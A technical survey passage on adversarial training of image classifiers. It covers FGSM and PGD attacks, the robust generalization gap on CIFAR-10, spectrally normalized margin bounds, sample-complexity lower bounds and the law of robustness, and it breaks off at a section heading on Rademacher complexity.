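# Spectral normalization and the generalization gap of adversarial training

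## Adversarial training, its generalization gap and the spectral norm

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small input changes designed to fool it do not change its answer. At every training step, an attack alters the training inputs, within a fixed size limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered inputs. In image classification, the trained network often withstands attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new images. Researchers call this difference the robust generalization gap. Since 2018, several theorists have tied the gap to the norms of the network's weight matrices, especially the spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. If they are right about the cause, capping the spectral norms during training (spectral normalization) should shrink the gap.

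### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

A classifier network $f$ takes an input $x$ made of $D$ numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a very small change to an image could change a well-trained network's output so much that it misclassified the image. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

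Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples by their nearly linear behaviour and high-dimensional inputs. If a unit computes $w^\top x$ and each of its $D$ inputs changes by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, the output grows by $\varepsilon m D$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have $D = 3{,}072$. With $m = 0.1$, changing each pixel value by only $\varepsilon = 0.03$, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the output by about 9.

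A statement about robustness must specify the size of the perturbation and the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the largest absolute value of its entries, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ limits the combined change across all pixels. Sizes in the two norms are not interchangeable. A common $\ell_\infty$ size on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 pixel values, a perturbation of that size can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255 \approx 1.74$.

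Write $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, the number that training tries to lower and that is large when the correct class $y$ scores badly. The worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is

$$\delta^*(x) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

For a deep network this maximization is intractable, so attacks approximate it using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step. It treats the loss as linear around $x$ and moves as far as the size limit allows in the direction of steepest increase. With $g = \nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)$, that gives

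$$\delta_{\text{FGM}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\ \ (\ell_2), \qquad \delta_{\text{FGM}} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\ \ (\ell_\infty).$$

The $\ell_\infty$ version is often called FGSM, for fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against a normally trained network. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers.

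The projected gradient method (PGM, also called projected gradient descent or PGD) repeats the step. It moves by a small step size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point, moves again, and after each move projects the perturbation back into the allowed region:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\nu_t\big),$$

where $\nu_t$ is the FGM direction at the current point, scaled to size 1. Under $\ell_\infty$ the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and under $\ell_2$ it shortens any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$. The repetition matters because the loss of a deep network is not really linear over the whole region, and a single long step can overshoot the places where it is highest.

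### Training against the attack

The objective that later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put the attack inside the training problem. On a sample of $n$ labelled inputs it reads

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

with $w$ standing for all the weights. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. In practice each training step runs PGD on a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and updates the weights.

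The worst perturbation changes when the weights change, so this gradient might not point the right way. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions and exact maximizers. Networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

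They also needed evidence that PGD comes close to the true inner maximum, so they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same test image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would do much better. The experiment makes this conjecture reasonable but falls well short of proving it, since any number of restarts could miss a rare maximum.

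Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples, and its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size, as a control, left that error at 86% or more. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained networks against FGSM at larger $\varepsilon$, the networks had no robustness to PGD. They had overfitted to the narrow family of perturbations that a one-step attack produces.

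For CIFAR-10, their main model was a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections), widened tenfold. They trained it against PGD under $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale, using seven steps of size 2. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. Robust accuracy measured against a particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation within $\varepsilon$, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed.

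### How large the gap is

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives robust accuracy of about 96% on the training set and 47% on the test set, a gap of 49 points, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The theoretical literature has repeated these figures ever since.

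Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same 47% with a wide residual network, and a gap of about 50 points. On MNIST, the same procedure gave them around 90% robust test accuracy with only a small gap, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the data.

Ordinary training makes a useful comparison. The widened ResNet of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% test accuracy when they trained it on clean images, so its ordinary gap cannot have exceeded 4.8 points. With the attack inside the training loop the same kind of network nearly fits its training set and then loses about half of that accuracy on new images. (Late in training the robust test accuracy can even fall while the training figure still climbs, which is known as robust overfitting.)

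Evaluators have since largely replaced single PGD runs with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares recent robust models on CIFAR-10 at the same $\ell_\infty$ size of 8 and finds robust accuracy between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy between 82% and 94%. The best of these models have much higher robust accuracy than the 2017 network, even though AutoAttack is a harder test. But the generalization gap remains, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, still list a smaller robust generalization gap among the main achievements of their new training method.

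### Spectral norm, Lipschitz constant and margin

The theory starts from how much a network's output can change when its input changes. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|W\|_2$, is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it depends on the stretching in every direction. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 stretches vectors along the first axis threefold and leaves those along the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9+1}\approx 3.16$.

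A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For a linear layer that is the spectral norm. ReLU has constant 1, since it never moves two values further apart. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the usual recipe for whole networks: Lipschitz bounds multiply when functions are composed, so for a network $f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x))$ with $L$ layers and 1-Lipschitz activations $\sigma$,

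$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \ \le\ \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Suppose a network has two layers with spectral norms 3 and 2, with a ReLU between them. A perturbation of length 0.1 is at most 0.3 long after the first layer. The ReLU does not lengthen it, and the second layer at most doubles it, so the output moves by at most 0.6, which is the product of the spectral norms, 6, times 0.1. Convolutional layers are also linear maps, so the same product bound holds for them, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

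The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound, and often a loose one. For example, if the first layer is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 and the second is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, the combined map has norm 3 but the product is 6, because the layers stretch different axes. The two are equal only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer has already stretched most. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) describes the product as typically pessimistic for this reason. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that a small product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

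The product formula leaves out normalization layers, which rescale the activations inside a network and are common in ResNets. According to *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), these layers can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has a controlled norm. Applying results for plain layered networks to such architectures therefore requires care.

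The remaining ingredient is the margin. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class,

$$f(x)_y - \max_{j\ne y} f(x)_j ,$$

so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The robust margin is the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations of $x$. Lipschitz constant and margin together give a guarantee for a single input. If the output moves by at most $r$ in length, the difference between two scores moves by at most $\sqrt2\,r$. In the two-layer example, with $r = 0.6$, no $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.1 can change the prediction on an input whose margin exceeds about 0.85.

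### The spectral bound on the generalization gap

A guarantee for one input does not cover unseen data. Learning theory bounds the error on unseen data by the error on the training sample plus a penalty that grows with the richness of the function class. Penalties based on the number of parameters are useless for networks with many more parameters than training samples. In 2017, two groups derived bounds for ordinary, non-adversarial training that use norms of the weights instead of the parameter count.

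The result that the adversarial literature uses most is due to Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Take a ReLU network with $L$ layers of at most $h$ units and inputs of length at most $B$, and fix a margin $\gamma > 0$. Then with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of $n$ training samples,

$$L_0(f)\ \le\ \hat L_\gamma(f) + \mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln(Ln/\eta)}{\gamma^2\,n}}\right).$$

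Here $L_0(f)$ is the probability that the network misclassifies a new input, and $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training inputs on which its margin is $\gamma$ or less. Everything that depends on the learned weights in the second term sits in the spectral complexity

$$\Phi(f) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2^2\ \cdot\ \sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The product is the square of the Lipschitz bound from the previous section. It appears because all the other layers amplify a small error in one layer's weights on its way to the output. The product can grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers contribute a factor of 1 if each has spectral norm 1, about 3,300 if each has spectral norm 1.5, and more than a million if each has spectral norm 2.

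Each term in the sum is a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. It ranges from 1, for a matrix that acts along a single direction, to $h$, for one that stretches all $h$ directions equally, so it measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. For two diagonal layers, one with entries 3 and 1 and the other with entries 2 and 1, the product of the squared spectral norms is 36, the sum is $10/9 + 5/4$, and $\Phi$, the product of these two numbers, is 85.

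The penalty grows with the norm of the inputs and with the network's depth and width, and it halves when the number of samples quadruples. Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's changes neither the function a ReLU network computes nor $\Phi$.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had proved a closely related bound by a different route. For ReLU networks, and apart from logarithmic factors, their penalty is $BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ with

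$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\ \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W$. This sum is at most $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$, and by Hölder's inequality $R \le L\sqrt{h\,\Phi}$. The penalty is thus never worse than that of Neyshabur and colleagues, up to logarithms, and they acknowledge as much. (Bartlett and colleagues use the name spectral complexity for $R$. Later papers on robust generalization mostly work with $\Phi$.)

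Both penalties divide by the margin and would be meaningless otherwise. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes all scores and margins ten times larger but changes no predictions. A bound that contained the margin but not the norms would then look ten times better for the same classifier, which is why *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) treats such a bound as invalid. A bound with the norms but not the margin would look ten times worse. The two changes cancel in the ratio $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$.

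Bartlett and colleagues also found support for the ratio in experiments. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones, using plain gradient descent without regularization. The product of spectral norms kept rising long after the test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. At the end of training, the raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels, whereas the normalized margins were clearly smaller for the random labels, on which a network cannot generalize. This is good evidence that the normalized quantity tracks difficulty, but it comes from one architecture, and differences between two reasonable ways of training are harder to detect than the difference between true and random labels.

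The bounds are weak as numerical guarantees. Neyshabur and colleagues observe that theirs is trivial when the product of the spectral norms exceeds $\gamma\sqrt n/(2B)$, because a bound above 1 excludes no error rate. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 that threshold is about $112\,\gamma/B$, and a product below it is necessary but not sufficient for a useful bound. They also concede that a bound Dziugaite and Roy evaluated numerically in 2017 is much tighter than either of the spectral ones. Any value the spectral bounds have comes from identifying a quantity that rises and falls with the generalization gap.

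### From the bound to the question

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) proves a version of the formula for robust margins in which the only change is that $B$ becomes $B+\varepsilon$. With CIFAR-10 pixel values between 0 and 1, $B$ can be as large as 55, and even an $\ell_2$ attack of length 1.74 then raises the penalty by only about 3%. The observed gap, however, grows from under 5 points to 49. If the formula explains this increase, nearly all of it must come from the weights and margins that adversarial training produces. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a larger $\Phi$ is a likely contributor.

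Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, had already proposed rescaling each layer during adversarial training as a remedy, so that its spectral norm stays at or below a set value $\beta$. Under this cap, $\Phi$ cannot exceed $\beta^{2L}Lh$. The cap directly limits the product, but each term of the sum can still be anything from 1 to $h$. Shrinking the weights of a trained ReLU network does not help, because the margins shrink in proportion and $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ does not change. Spectral normalization can therefore improve the bound only if it leads training to a different function, one with larger margins relative to the spectral norms it is allowed.

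None of this establishes that a large $\Phi$ causes the robust generalization gap. An upper bound limits the gap when $\Phi$ is small but does not determine it when $\Phi$ is large. An adversarially trained network might generalize badly for an unrelated reason, such as a training set too small for the harder task, as Schmidt and colleagues suspect. So we need to find out whether a large $\Phi$ makes the robust generalization gap large, and whether capping the spectral norms closes it.

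## Proofs that robust learning needs more samples

The spectral bounds are upper bounds on the generalization gap. Lower-bound proofs instead fix a way of generating data and show that every learning method fails on such data without enough samples, whatever its architecture or regularizer. They therefore apply to adversarial training with spectral normalization, but the data they use are much simpler than photographs.

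### One sample for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues start from a Gaussian model with two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input is $x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma\xi$, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt D$ and $\xi$ is standard normal noise in $D$ dimensions. The classes are therefore spherical Gaussians centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and a typical coordinate of a centre has size 1.

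For ordinary accuracy, a single labelled sample is enough as long as $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $D^{1/4}$. The learner sets $w = yx$ and classifies a new input by the sign of $w^\top x$. Each weight is the true value plus noise of size $\sigma$. On a new input, the true parts add up to about $D$, while the noisy parts have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving something of order $\sigma^2\sqrt D$. The true parts dominate when $\sigma^2$ is well below $\sqrt D$, which gives the condition on $\sigma$.

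An $\ell_\infty$ attacker prevents this cancellation. The worst attack lowers a linear score by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, so every noisy weight counts with its full absolute value. If $\sigma$ is large, a weight learned from one sample has an average size of about $0.8\,\sigma$, and the attack lowers the score by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma D$, against a signal of $D$. Averaging $n$ samples shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack stops working once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ is somewhat below 1, which requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ samples, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt D$ when $\sigma$ is of order $D^{1/4}$.

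Take $D = 3072$, as in CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 4$, centres whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and an attack of size $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Before the attack the correct class has an average score of 3,072 however many samples the learner has averaged, and the one-sample classifier already misclassifies fewer than one new input in a thousand. Under attack the picture is different (robust error is the share of inputs that the attack gets misclassified):

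| Samples averaged | Score lost to the attack | Spread of the score (one standard deviation) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,055 | 914 | about 98% |
| 4 | 2,751 | 496 | about 26% |
| 9 | 2,073 | 370 | about 0.4% |
| 16 | 1,792 | 314 | below 0.01% |

A learner who knew $\theta^*$ exactly would lose only 1,536 to the attack. So a robust classifier exists, but one sample doesn't give the learner enough information to find it.

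The table follows one particular method. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method escapes the growth with dimension. If $\sigma$ is a constant times $D^{1/4}$ and

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt D}{\log D},$$

then any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/D)$. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a robust error of one half, so below this sample size learning is close to useless. Averaging achieves a robust error of 1% with a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt D$ samples for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/4$, and the two results therefore match up to the logarithm.

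The proof treats $\theta^*$ as random, with standard normal entries. After $n$ samples, the learner's best estimate of the centre is a vector $m$, the average of the samples multiplied by $n/(\sigma^2+n)$. This factor is close to zero while $n$ is far below $\sigma^2$. Given these samples, new positive inputs form a Gaussian cloud around $m$, and new negative inputs form an identical cloud around $-m$. If no entry of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, an attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on the origin, so no classifier trained on those samples can do better than chance. The entries of $m$ have standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, so they stay below $\varepsilon$ until $n$ reaches roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/\log D$.

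The theorem describes how the sample requirement grows, but it implies little for images the size of CIFAR-10's. In the example above, with one sample, the entries of $m$ have standard deviation 0.24, and the largest of the 3,072 is typically about 0.9. An attacker limited to 0.5 cannot carry out the full shift, so the proof does not rule out a method that needs only one sample to match what averaging achieves with nine.

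Schmidt and colleagues also name two ways real images might avoid the bound. The noise in the images might be smaller than $D^{1/4}$, or the learning method might contain prior information about the right classifier, as convolutional layers do to some extent. A spectral cap could help only by supplying such information. It supplies none in the Gaussian model, because the averaging classifier is linear and rescaling its weights to meet a cap changes none of its predictions.

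They also apply a classical margin bound, a linear analogue of the spectral bounds, to the same data. The bound requires a number of samples that grows with $D$ even for ordinary accuracy, although one sample is enough. A bound based on the ratio of norms to margins can therefore completely fail to capture the difference between the ordinary and the robust task.

### A data model where thresholding removes the extra cost

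MNIST has almost no robust generalization gap, and a second model shows one possible reason. In this model, each class is centred on a corner of the cube $\{-1,+1\}^D$, and each coordinate of an input agrees with its class's corner with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. This Bernoulli model resembles black-and-white images with many flipped pixels. One sample is again enough for ordinary accuracy if $\tau$ is at least a constant times $D^{-1/4}$. For $D=3072$ and an error of 1%, the explicit condition is $\tau\ge 0.165$, so it is enough for each pixel to agree with its class's corner about two-thirds of the time.

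Linear classifiers again need more samples to be robust, on the order of $\sqrt D/\log D$ for attacks of about size $\tau$. For $\varepsilon$ above $3\tau$ (here about 0.5), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, even with unlimited data. A nonlinear step that first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ removes the problem, because it recovers the clean input exactly after any perturbation smaller than 1. With this step, the one-sample classifier has a robust error of at most 1% for every $\varepsilon<1$.

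Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed significantly fewer samples to reach good robust accuracy. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. How much extra data robustness needs therefore depends on the dataset and on whether the architecture suits it.

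Rounding in this example is a jump with no finite Lipschitz constant, but a ramp that is flat within $\varepsilon$ of $-1$ and $+1$ and rises in between has the same effect with slope $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Flatness near the data protects the classifier, and a spectral cap does not produce that flatness because it only limits the steepest slope.

### More data and the cost in clean accuracy

More samples improve robustness in both models, but they do not necessarily bring the robust classifier closer to the ordinary one on clean inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min et al., 2020) proves this for Gaussian and Bernoulli data. The gap in that paper is the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model minus that of the ordinarily trained model, not the robust generalization gap.

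The analysis uses a linear classifier with the loss $-y\,w^\top x$ and limits the size of each weight. Ordinary training pushes every weight to its limit, giving it the same sign as the average of $yx$ in that coordinate. Adversarial training does so only where this average exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. Where the average is smaller, the attacker could more than cancel the coordinate's contribution, so the best weight is zero.

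Suppose each coordinate has true mean $\mu_0$ and noise $\sigma_0$. When $\varepsilon>\mu_0$, more data bring the average closer to $\mu_0$ and so below $\varepsilon$. The robust learner then discards the coordinate more reliably while the ordinary learner uses it more reliably, so the gap between them widens with every sample. When $\varepsilon<\mu_0$, the gap grows at first but eventually shrinks to zero. With $\mu_0=1$ and $\sigma_0=2$, the theorem guarantees growth up to about 6 samples for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and about 24 for $\varepsilon=0.95$. The Bernoulli model behaves similarly. In simulations of one-dimensional linear regression with Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues saw the gap grow with every added sample even at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

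The permanent widening is of limited concern, because if $\varepsilon>\mu_0$ in every coordinate, the attacker can move the two class centres past each other and no method could be robust. The temporary widening is more relevant to image data, where the classes usually lie much further apart than the attack can reach. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), a follow-up, reports that extra data can help robust models, hurt them, or make their test loss fall, rise and fall again. These results don't contradict the sample-size theorems, because a model can gain robustness from more data and still fall further behind an ordinary model on clean images.

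### How large the network must be

Even with unlimited data, a network may be too small to represent a robust classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network sizes needed for robust training accuracy and for robust test accuracy. It assumes that points of different classes are separated by a minimum distance, much larger than the attack can move a point.

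Fitting the training set robustly takes comparatively few parameters. A ReLU network with about $nD$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify $n$ separated samples correctly under every allowed perturbation. For CIFAR-10, $nD$ is about 154 million. Such a network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{nD}$ parameters, or about 12,000 for CIFAR-10.

Robust test accuracy can require an exponentially larger network, even when a hyperplane separates the two classes. The construction places points on a grid in the first $D-1$ coordinates, with $K$ positions per coordinate, and gives each grid position an arbitrary label. In the last coordinate, positive points sit slightly above $1/2$ and negative points slightly below. An ordinary classifier needs only the last coordinate. But an attacker can move any point to exactly $1/2$ with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must get the label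 from the grid position. To handle every possible labelling, the network needs a VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in all possible ways) of at least $0.05\,K^{D-1}$. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the network must be exponentially large in $D$. With $K=2$ and $D=3072$, the grid has $2^{3071}$ positions.

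Under the same construction, a learner with a realistic training set fails to be robust even with an unlimited network. The samples give labels only for the positions they contain, so the learner has to guess the label of an attacked input at any other position.

What makes the example instructive here is that a smooth robust classifier exists. Li and colleagues write it down for any two separated classes $A$ and $C$, using the distances $d(x,A)$ and $d(x,C)$ from an input to each:

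$$f^*(x)=\frac{d(x,C)-d(x,A)}{d(x,A)+d(x,C)}.$$

The classifier's Lipschitz constant is 2 divided by the minimum distance between the classes, and it withstands every perturbation smaller than half that distance. So a robust classifier with a small Lipschitz constant may exist even when no network of practical size can represent it. Capping spectral norms steers training towards smooth functions, but it cannot add the capacity the network lacks.

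Li and colleagues conjecture that weak robust test accuracy in practice comes from networks' limited expressive power rather than poor training algorithms. Their theorem supports this only in the worst case, because the labels on the grid follow no pattern, while photographs of the same object share features that a network can reuse. If the data lie on a surface with only $k$ intrinsic dimensions, the required network size is exponential in roughly $k$ instead of the input dimension $D$. They cite an estimate of about 10 intrinsic dimensions for MNIST, against 784 pixels, which makes the required size far smaller.

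### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant, which a spectral cap controls directly, enters through Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider labels that are numbers between $-1$ and $1$ and contain noise, with a variance $s^2>0$ that no function of the input can predict. A model whose average squared error on the training set is below $s^2$ has therefore fitted some of the noise. For a class of functions with $p$ parameters, they prove that any member that fits the data this well has a Lipschitz constant $K$ of at least about

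$$K \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nD}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Fitting noisy data at all takes only about $n$ parameters, while fitting them smoothly takes about $nD$.

The proof needs the inputs to satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which smooth functions are nearly constant on most of the data. Formally, the probability that a bounded function with Lipschitz constant $K$ deviates from its average by $t$ or more must be at most $2\exp(-Dt^2/(2cK^2))$, for some constant $c$. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 satisfies this condition.

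In a simplified case, the labels are coin flips, 0 or 1, and we choose one function with Lipschitz constant $K$ before drawing the data. Since the function hardly varies, either the region where it equals 0 or the region where it equals 1 has probability at most about $\exp(-D/K^2)$. To fit all $n$ labels, the function needs about $n/2$ inputs to land in that rare region, which happens with probability about $\exp(-nD/K^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent. A class with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of about $e^{p}$ functions, up to logarithms. One of them has a fair chance of fitting the data only if $e^{p}$ is large enough to offset $\exp(-nD/K^2)$, so $p$ must be at least about $nD/K^2$. Solving for $K$ gives the formula.

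For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a network with 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{nD/p}$ is about 3.9. It falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters. These values are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem's constants are loose and real images may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry condition on the inputs. For arbitrary bounded data, the guarantee weakens to $K$ of order $n^{1/D}$. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $D = 3072$, $n^{1/D}$ is about 1.004, so the general law places almost no constraint on image models. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers dependent samples and models with several outputs, such as classifiers with one score per class. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes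 the original limit on the size of the weights for shallow networks. A classifier that outputs only a class has no useful Lipschitz constant, so *The Price of Robustness* (2026) instead measures how stable the predicted class is, and derives a similar law for finite families of classifiers.

### From smooth fitting to the robust gap

These laws relate the fit on the training set to smoothness and don't address robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust generalization as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this connection for squared loss and $\ell_2$ attacks of size $\varepsilon$.

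Let $\hat R$ be the average squared error on the clean training set. An attack can move the prediction by at most $K\varepsilon$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\varepsilon)^2$. On new data the loss cannot fall below the noise $s^2$, with or without an attack. Subtracting gives

$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\ \ge\ s^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

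Suppose $s^2 = 0.25$ and $\hat R=0.01$. If $K\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap is at least $0.25-0.04=0.21$. If $K\varepsilon=0.4$, the lower bound is zero. So a smoother function that still fits the noise has a larger guaranteed gap, because its robust training loss is low but its test loss cannot be low.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training widens the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 as much as it does. Its right-hand side is largest at $\varepsilon=0$, where it describes ordinary overfitting to noisy labels. The inequality shows that this overfitting persists under attack when $K$ is small.

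More and colleagues then combine it with an upper bound on the gap from Rademacher complexity (such bounds often depend on dimension too). For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant $K$, this recovers $K$ of order $n^{1/D}$, whatever the attack size. When they restrict the class to functions with small robust loss, the lower bound on $K$ does depend on $\varepsilon$. It is informative only if the training error is below the noise level by more than a constant times $n^{-1/D}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/D}$ is about 0.996, and the training error can be at most 1 below the noise level. The proof's constant is too large for the condition to hold, and reducing $n^{-1/D}$ to one half would take $2^{3072}$ samples. The result also does not involve the number of parameters or cover the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use.

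### What a spectral cap can and cannot do

Capping the spectral norm of each of $L$ layers at $\beta$ limits the network's Lipschitz constant to $\beta^L$. By the law of robustness, a model with $p$ parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of about $\sqrt{nD/p}$ to fit noisy labels below the noise level, so it cannot do so if $\beta^L$ is smaller. With ten layers, 10 million parameters, and the law's unknown constant set to 1, the required value is 3.9. A cap of $\beta=1$ allows only 1, while $\beta=1.15$ allows about 4.0, just above the requirement. Because $\beta$ is raised to the power of the depth, a small change in it can determine whether the network can memorize noise.

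The law requires noisy labels, so it constrains classifiers little on a data set whose labels are nearly all correct. It also assumes that the outputs must match labels on a fixed scale. A classifier is correct whenever its margin is positive, so a network with a capped Lipschitz constant can still classify every mislabelled image as labelled, with proportionally smaller margins. For a network of a given size, the law rules out having both a small Lipschitz constant and large margins on noisy data. Capping the constant therefore need not improve the ratio of norms to margins, on which the spectral bounds depend.

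If the cap stops the network from fitting its training set, robust training accuracy falls, which by itself narrows the gap. Robust test accuracy may rise because the network no longer memorizes noise, or fall because the network can no longer represent a robust classifier. Researchers testing spectral normalization therefore have to report robust test accuracy as well as the gap.

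## Bounds from Rademacher complexity, from linear classifiers to deep networks

The sample-size theorems each assume a particular data distribution. Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of functions fits noise, gives guarantees that hold for any distribution. In 2018 two groups began to compute it for classifiers under attack. They largely settled the linear case right away, but deep networks took several more years.

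### Fitting random signs

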